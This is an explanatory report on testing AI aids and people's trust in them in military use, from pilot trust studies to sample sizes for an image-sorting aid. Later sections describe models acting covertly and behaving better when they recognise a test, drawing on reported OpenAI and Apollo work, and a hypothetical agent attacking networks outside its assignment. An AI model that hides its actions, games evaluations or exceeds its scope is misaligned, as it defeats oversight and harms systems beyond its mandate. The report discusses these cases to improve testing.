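DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, faced the same difficulty in its Air Combat Evolution programme. According to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, test pilots flew in an L-29 jet trainer whose cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* reported that researchers had modelled pilots' trust from these responses and from how pilots used the system. Their next step was to compare that trust with what the dogfighting software could do.

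Without that comparison, it is hard to judge attempts to improve trust. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell put pilots through live combat manoeuvres with agents that only appeared to be flying the aircraft. When the researchers added a system to calibrate the pilots' attention, trust and task performance rose and mental workload fell. The system may have helped, but the tasks did not involve flying, so pilots could also have done better at them by paying too little attention to the aircraft.

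When one machine in a group fails, the failure may affect how pilots see the rest. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust within human-machine teams* describes research by Joseph Lyons, who tried to help fighter pilots judge each drone separately by giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities. He found no significant evidence that this affected the pilots' trust. Lyons cautioned that other researchers need to repeat the study elsewhere, and urged them to test theories of trust in realistic settings with people who are not students.

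### Real stakes in the F-16

These results may not predict behaviour in combat. The cadets' mistakes in identifying pictures harmed no one, and Lushenko's officers knew that his weapons were imaginary. He acknowledges that his survey couldn't reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a real crisis. Highland's pilots were in real aircraft, but no enemy was trying to kill them.

The best field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground and pulls it up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which has an interest in the result, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The laboratory also says that three-quarters of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a controllable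 aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these.

The saves are good evidence that the system works, but they don't measure trust. A pilot who has blacked out relies on the system only by having left it on, perhaps because he trusts it or because his squadron requires it. The counts also omit nuisance activations, in which the system pulls up an aircraft that was in no danger. These could interrupt an attack and might lead pilots to switch the system off. Air Force researchers found that test pilots' trust depended on avoiding such activations, on a recovery manoeuvre like the one pilots would choose themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

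*Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots. Their trust was related to their own characteristics, the situation and what they had learned about the system, as in earlier research on automation. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a longer field study. Interviews can reveal reasons that a fixed questionnaire leaves out.

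These pilots' lives could depend on the system, so the agreement with earlier research gives some support to laboratory theories about what influences trust. It doesn't show that laboratory error rates would be the same in combat. High stakes might make an operator check advice more carefully, or overload her so badly that she follows it without checking. Kahn and colleagues' 8.3 per cent can therefore be used to compare cadets with civilians, but not to predict how often officers would follow bad advice in a war.

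Auto GCAS is also unusually easy to judge. It has one purpose, which every pilot shares, and the hazard it detects is terrain, not an enemy trying to deceive it. An image aid's mistakes are harder to notice, and an enemy may try to cause them. Pilots' experience with Auto GCAS is therefore a much better guide to trust in another emergency safety system than to trust in an image aid.

### The same results under other definitions

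Each team's choice of definition affects what its results appear to show.

| Study and participants | What the researchers recorded | What another definition would change |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn: 9,000 members of the public | General attitudes to AI, and switched answers | If trust is the act of relying, people with moderate familiarity trusted AI most, whatever their attitudes |
| Kahn and colleagues: 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | General attitudes, and responses to right and wrong advice | As an attitude, trust was almost equal. As reliance, the public trusted AI more |
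| Lit and colleagues: 15 laboratory participants | Use of a chatbot's advice, and opinions of it | As reliance, most trusted the bad chatbot. As an attitude, anyone who followed advice she doubted did not |
| Lushenko: nearly 100 senior officers | Ratings of imaginary technologies | As reliance, there is no result, because nobody used anything |
| Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard: ten practitioners | Accounts of what trust means | If trust requires giving up control, pilots who insist on keeping it do not trust the system |
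| Highland: nine pilots | Checks, disengagement, workload and ratings | As warranted trust, there is no result until someone changes or compares the agent's performance |
| Lyons and colleagues: 142 fighter pilots | Stated attitudes to a system in service | As reliance, the evidence would have to be records of whether pilots left it on |

The West Point experiment shows how much a finding can depend on the definition of trust. A headquarters that defined trust as an attitude could report that officer training makes no difference to trust in AI. If it defined trust as reliance, it could report that training reduces trust, and a reader might wrongly conclude that cadets need encouragement to use AI. If it asked whether people relied on AI when they should, it could report that cadets did better, at least at resisting wrong advice. All three reports would use the same data, and none would prove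 that training caused any difference.

The office's definition of trust in the image aid depends on how many errors the analyst expects, and neither the West Point experiment nor Lushenko's survey could test it. Kahn and colleagues didn't ask cadets how often they expected the AI to be wrong, and Lushenko told officers how precise each imaginary technology was instead of asking what they expected. An office can use the aircraft experiment's method of giving people both right and wrong advice, but would have to add a question about expected errors.

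An intelligence agency would also have to test its own analysts, because results from one group are a poor substitute for another's. Members of the public followed wrong advice about twice as often as cadets, and cadets rated AI differently from senior officers. None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts. In the Southampton interviews, the people with the most similar jobs said they preferred to keep evaluating a system as they used it, but nobody observed whether they did.

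## Testing the definition and deciding when to retest

The office claims that fewer than 0.2 per cent of the images its image aid marks empty contain a launcher. This claim needs careful testing because launchers are rare. The office also claims that analysts dismiss only the images they are allowed to dismiss, which needs careful testing because people may work differently when they know someone is testing them.

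### How many images the aid has to get right

The obvious test is to open a random sample of the images that the aid marked empty and count the launchers. If exactly 0.2 per cent of such images held one, the chance of finding none in *n* images would be 0.998 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent at 1,497 images. If the office opens 1,497 and finds no launcher, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.2 per cent.

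Even a good aid will usually fail this test. In the worked example, the true error rate was 0.106 per cent, about half the limit. An aid with that error rate has only about a 20 per cent chance of checking 1,497 images without a miss. The office can raise that chance by allowing a few misses, but must then open many more images to keep the same confidence.

| Misses allowed | Images to open | Chance that an aid with a true error rate of 0.106% passes | Review time |
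|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,497 | 20% | 50 hours |
| 5 | About 5,300 | 51% | 177 hours |
| 14 | About 11,000 | 80% | 367 hours |

In every row, an aid exactly at the 0.2 per cent limit has no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing. That protection weakens if the developer can keep trying. If an aid at the limit takes the test that allows no misses ten times, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. The office should therefore choose a row and decide how many attempts to allow before anyone sees a result.

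A test that takes less work starts with 100 images known to hold launchers and counts how many the aid flags. The share flagged estimates the aid's sensitivity, which the office can convert into an error rate with the formula it used to write the definition. If 1 per cent of images hold a launcher and the aid correctly marks 95 per cent of empty images as empty, its sensitivity has to exceed about 81 per cent to meet the definition. If the aid flags 90 of the 100 images, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 82 to 95 per cent. The aid passes because the whole interval is above 81 per cent.

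The smaller test depends on several assumptions:

- No more than 1 per cent of images hold a launcher. At 5 per cent, the aid's sensitivity would have to exceed about 96 per cent, and 90 hits would clearly fail. Even 100 hits out of 100 would put the bottom of the interval at about 96 per cent, right on the line.
- The 95 per cent specificity is roughly correct. This matters less, because at 90 per cent the required sensitivity would rise only to about 82 per cent.
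- The 100 launchers are as hard to find as the ones the aid will meet. If they come from images in which analysts spotted a launcher at once, the aid will score too well.
- The images are independent. Ten pictures of each of ten launchers are closer to ten pieces of evidence than to 100.

Luck still affects the score. An aid that finds 90 per cent of launchers in the long run will find at least 90 in a test of 100 only about 58 per cent of the time. With 200 launcher images and a pass mark of 174, it would pass about 93 per cent of the time.

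The definition also calls for separate results for each viewing angle and type of camouflage. If the office divides its 100 images evenly among four types of camouflage, it has 25 of each, and only a perfect score would put the whole interval above 81 per cent. An aid with 90 per cent sensitivity would get a perfect score for a given type only about 7 per cent of the time. The office needs at least 100 images of each type, or it has to accept that the separate results will reveal only gross failures.

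It also matters who holds the images. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets Department of Defense rules for the operational testing of AI, requires testers to use an independent set of data that does not overlap with the development data, and not to share it with the developer. The test data must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall among the measures to report. The office should ask for recall, also called sensitivity, because overall accuracy hardly changed in the worked example when the aid became unsafe to use.

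### Testing the analysts

A good aid can still fail if analysts use it in the wrong conditions. To check whether they do, the office could run a trial with ten trained analysts on normal shifts. Each analyst would again receive 1,000 images marked empty. She may dismiss 600 of them unopened but should open the other 400, because they follow a report of decoys.

Suppose the analysts dismiss 85 per cent of the images inside the conditions and 60 per cent of those outside. The 25-point drop shows that the report had some effect, but far too little. By the figures in the worked example, the average analyst's 510 justified dismissals save the equivalent of about 478 minutes and her 240 unjustified ones lose about 536, so the office would have been better off if she had opened every image.

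| Who decides | Net result per 1,000 images, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Analyst alone, opening every image | 0 |
| Aid alone, with every image marked empty dismissed | 331 lost |
| Analysts with the aid, at 85% inside and 60% outside | 58 lost |
| Analysts with the aid, following the definition exactly | 563 gained |

*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes an official request for this kind of comparison. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for a system that could test people alone, AI alone and the two together, to find out whether the team does better than either. With the aid, these analysts do better than the aid does alone but worse than they would without it.

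The loss depends on the number of decoy images. If only 100 of the 1,000 images had arrived after the report, the same two rates would have produced a gain of about 583 minutes. The analysts would still fail the test, because the claim is that they dismiss only what the definition allows. Insisting on this matters in practice because the enemy decides how many decoys to use.

Questionnaire answers can't change a failed result. The analysts might give the aid moderate scores, say they understand its limits, and rate their own caution highly. Those answers could help explain why they kept dismissing images, but the result would stand because they hadn't opened those images.

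The office should set its pass marks before the test. It might require at least 80 per cent reliance inside the conditions and allow no more than 5 per cent outside them. It can be lenient with the first figure, which concerns whether the aid is worth having, while the second concerns missed launchers. The commander should make both judgements.

If ten analysts each make 400 decisions outside the conditions, the 4,000 decisions are not independent, because one analyst who never reads intelligence reports could make 400 mistakes. The office should report each analyst's rates and require every analyst to pass. Even if all ten pass, as many as 26 per cent of similar analysts could still fail, at the same 95 per cent confidence.

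To test trust as well as reliance, the office can ask each analyst how many launchers she expects in every 1,000 images marked empty, once in normal conditions and again after the decoy report. Her answer should rise from about 1 to about 4. If she says 4 but keeps dismissing images, she knows about the danger, so the office should find out whether she has too much work.

The trial should resemble ordinary work as closely as possible, to limit the laboratory effect that Tate describes among doctors using AI. The office could tell its analysts that some of their images are tests without saying which. A second analyst would open every image they dismiss, so that no real launcher goes unseen.

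The Department of Defense manual also requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. To test this, they could cut the number of real launchers among the flagged images by a third, as the decoys did in the worked example, and record whether the analyst reports the change. This would be fairer than hiding snow scenes among the images marked empty, which she may never open.

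The manual lists "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" among the things to evaluate, but it gives no measure of that confidence and sets no minimum level. A written definition of trust would supply both.

### When the right answer is late or missing

The 100 launcher images are useful only if somebody knows what they show. The office could create some by parking launchers in the desert under camouflage and photographing them with the same satellite. It would then know the right answers, though its own crews might not hide a launcher the way the enemy does. It could also use images of the real enemy that other intelligence has since confirmed, but these leave out the launchers nobody ever found.

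Two analysts can also review the same images separately. Suppose the first finds 20 launchers and the second finds 18, including 15 that the first also found. The first analyst found five in six of the second's launchers. If she found the same share of all the launchers, there were 24. Together the analysts found 23, so both probably missed about one. This estimate assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to miss the best-hidden launchers, the real total is higher.

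Sometimes the office won't learn what an image showed until months later. In the meantime, it should record the image, the version of the aid, its output and the analyst's decision, and mark the result as unknown. It should not count unknown images as empty. If the office has confirmed 1,400 of its 1,497 images as empty and can't resolve the other 97, it can only rule out error rates above about 0.214 per cent, which is slightly above the limit. Even that figure assumes the 97 are typical, but they may be unresolved because they are the hardest to read.

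If the answers never arrive, the office has no good basis for letting analysts dismiss images. It could still use the aid to sort the queue, because an analyst with spare time will eventually open the images at the bottom.

### Including an adversary

An average over many attacks is a poor guide to how the aid will perform against an enemy, who can repeat whichever attack works. Suppose a red team, whose members play the enemy, photographs 100 launchers under each of four kinds of camouflage net. The aid finds 95 under each of three kinds and 60 under the fourth. If the office pooled the results, the aid would pass with a sensitivity of 86 per cent. An enemy who discovered the weakness would buy more of the fourth net. The office should therefore judge the aid by its worst result against the attacks the definition covers. It should then either have the developer fix the weakness or exclude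 that net from the definition.

Camouflage is one kind of attack. The Department of Defense manual also requires tests of data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data used to train or test a system, and of interrogation, in which an enemy queries the system for information. Interrogation would be a particular concern if the enemy could buy a copy of the aid and test camouflage nets on it in private. The Defense Innovation Unit's request, according to Peck, includes automated attacks on models and tests under operational stress with a degraded network. For the image office, a degraded network might mean a shift when the decoy report arrives late. Testing this would show how many images analysts dismiss before they learn of the report.

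### What should trigger a retest

Even a thorough test describes the aid, its users and the enemy only as they were when it was run. Testing people's trust in AI is "not 'one and done'", as Razin and Alexander put it, because models drift, users find new applications and tactics change quickly in a conflict. But one such change does not make all the old evidence worthless, and an office that reruns every test after every change will soon stop doing so. It helps to identify which evidence is out of date.

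| What changes | What is now in doubt | What to do before analysts dismiss images again |
|---|---|---|
| The version, alert threshold or sensor | The aid's sensitivity and specificity | Rerun the test with launcher images that the developer has not seen |
| The share of images with a launcher | Whether 81% sensitivity is enough | Recalculate the requirement and compare it with the existing results |
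| The enemy's camouflage or decoys | How well the aid works against this enemy | Find or stage new launcher images |
| The analysts, their training or their workload | Whether people use the aid correctly | Repeat the trial with analysts |
| The task, for example finding radar sites | Nearly everything | Write a new definition |

A new version may also require some work with analysts, because they have learned to expect the old version's mistakes. If the new version makes fewer mistakes but in different places, their experience could mislead them.

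A change in the enemy is easy to overlook because the aid itself stays the same. An aid that found 90 per cent of launchers in May could find far fewer in October with the same software and sensor. Stracuzzi and Speed make the same point about coronavirus tests, which may not detect new mutations equally well.

Use spreads to new tasks most easily with chat assistants, because a user only has to type a different request. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* cites a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. For questions about things that don't exist, the figure reached 94 per cent. A good record at summarising reports is therefore not a reason to rely on the same assistant for facts about an obscure missile.

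Drift is a gradual change in which the images stop resembling those the model learned from. There is no single event to act on, so the office has to keep checking. The definition calls for random checks of images marked empty, but these are unreliable. Suppose an analyst opens 500 of them a week, which takes nearly 17 hours, and raises the alarm if she finds two or more launchers. If decoys have pushed the error rate to 0.42 per cent, she will raise it in about 63 per cent of weeks. When nothing is wrong, she will still raise it in about 10 per cent of weeks.

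Planting known launcher images in the queue works much better for some changes. If the office plants 20 a week and raises the alarm when the aid misses five or more, it will detect a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, with a false alarm in about 4 per cent of normal weeks. But planted images show only camouflage the office already knows. If the enemy adopts a new net, the aid may keep finding the planted launchers while missing the real ones. The office still needs the random checks, though they are slow, to detect that kind of change.

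### Models that recognise a test

Chat assistants and agents can detect from a task's wording that it looks like an evaluation, and may behave better when they do. An image sorter can't detect that it is being tested. The closest problem for it is a flaw in the test data, such as images that are easier to classify because they have all been through the same compression software.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding information. In one model, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that it acted covertly less often when it believed this. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

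Suppose an agent recognises 80 per cent of its test runs as tests and always behaves well in them, but breaks a rule in 5 per cent of the remaining runs. The testers will see violations in 1 per cent of all runs, but the rate in service will be 5 per cent, because there the agent believes every task is real. Running more tests of the same kind will only make the 1 per cent estimate more precise.

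Testers can build test tasks from records of real work, so that the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. If they can read its reasoning, they can report results separately for runs in which it mentioned a test, though a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in service, which requires someone to monitor it after release. Where none of this is possible, an official should treat a clean test record as weaker evidence than the same record from an image sorter, and give the agent fewer permissions.

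### Agents that exceed their scope

A test result applies only to the task in the definition. If an agent takes on work that nobody assigned to it, the result doesn't cover that work, even if the agent does it well.

Suppose a supplier releases a new version of an agent that looks for weaknesses in an agency's own network. In a simulation, the old version attacked computers outside its assignment in 5 per cent of runs, and the new one would do so in 30 per cent.

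An agency that tested only the old version and accepted the new one as a routine upgrade would be relying on evidence about a much better-behaved system. Every new version of an agent should get a fresh test of scope, even if the supplier says only performance has changed.

The office should also count scope violations separately from task success. An agent that completes every task but enters a forbidden network in one run out of 50 would score 100 per cent on a test that recorded only completed tasks. The office would need 299 runs without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that violations occur in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, again assuming that the agent behaves the same in service. Limits that the agent can't change, such as a network connection that reaches only approved addresses, are worth having whatever the tests show.

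### What official guidance covers

The image aid fits current American test rules fairly well. The Department of Defense manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as an image sorter does. Programme managers have to write down what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Testers have to support prompt detection of drift and the ability to return to an earlier version if problems appear. The manual, which took effect in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so it leaves out chat assistants and most agents, which the department is now adopting fastest. An update is planned for when test procedures for generative AI and reinforcement learning have matured.

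The Department of Defense has also published guidance for earlier stages of development. It released the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and a companion on autonomous systems in September 2025.

The White House's deadline in NSPM-11 for standard test methods was early October 2026. Two senior White House officials are to review the methods before any publication, and some of the methods may be classified. The order also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. War on the Rocks objects that the order does not name an office to do the assurance work or direct any funding to it.

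The Pentagon's 2021 tenets encourage real-time monitoring, but Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of Responsible AI, told KJZZ that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. A project manager who skips monitoring may therefore only be ignoring advice. An office that wants monitoring should write it into its own definition and into the supplier's contract.

### The objection that testing is too slow for war

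Pentagon leaders have argued that delay is dangerous. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy called for feedback from operators "within days not years". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in testing and other areas "are now treated as operational risks".

This is partly right. While the office waits for a test result, its analysts keep opening images they could have dismissed, which in the worked example wastes the equivalent of 8,830 minutes for every 10,000 images. They may also miss launchers in images they never reach. The pace of war has also increased. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. An aid that takes a year to approve would have come too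 late for that war, which lasted 38 days.

But the tests described here don't take a year. If an analyst opens 300 images a shift, five analysts could check 1,497 images in a day. They could check 11,000 in about eight days, well within the 30 days that Hegseth allows for putting new commercial models into use. The launcher-image test is faster still once someone has built a set of images, but building the set is slow, which is a reason to start before the new version arrives. A separate GAO review, described in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, found that involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and using feedback from users could make weapons testing faster. The department's policies for most of its weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

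The office can also make partial use of a new version while testing it. From the day it arrives, analysts can use it to sort the queue but still open the images it marks empty. They get some benefit at little risk, and each image they open adds to the test. When the results are good enough, they start dismissing those images without opening them.

A September 2026 memo from Hegseth on defences against drones takes a similar approach, although it isn't specifically about AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials will issue conditional or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. They must reuse another service's test results, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This approach would suit the image aid as long as officials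 read "same use" strictly. They could save time by reusing another desk's results over desert, but not its results over forest.

If a commander needs the aid sooner, the office can lower the confidence level it requires. At 80 per cent confidence, the test with no misses allowed takes 804 images instead of 1,497, and an aid with an error rate of 0.106 per cent passes about 43 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent. But an aid with an error rate right at the limit also passes one time in five. In an emergency that might be a sensible choice, and making it openly is better than skipping the test and assuming the aid is good.

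War on the Rocks argues that hurried testing defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and they bypass it. That will happen in some units, but overloaded people also use systems they distrust, and a unit that must choose 1,000 targets in a day may have no practical way to bypass the software. Untested AI may then do more harm if operators keep using it than if they stop.

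The shortage of testers is a harder problem than the length of the tests. War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. It also says the department relies on vendors' benchmarks and has no independent way to measure whether Maven has improved since 2024. A five-shift test can be done quickly only if an office can spare five analysts and someone outside the supplier has the images.
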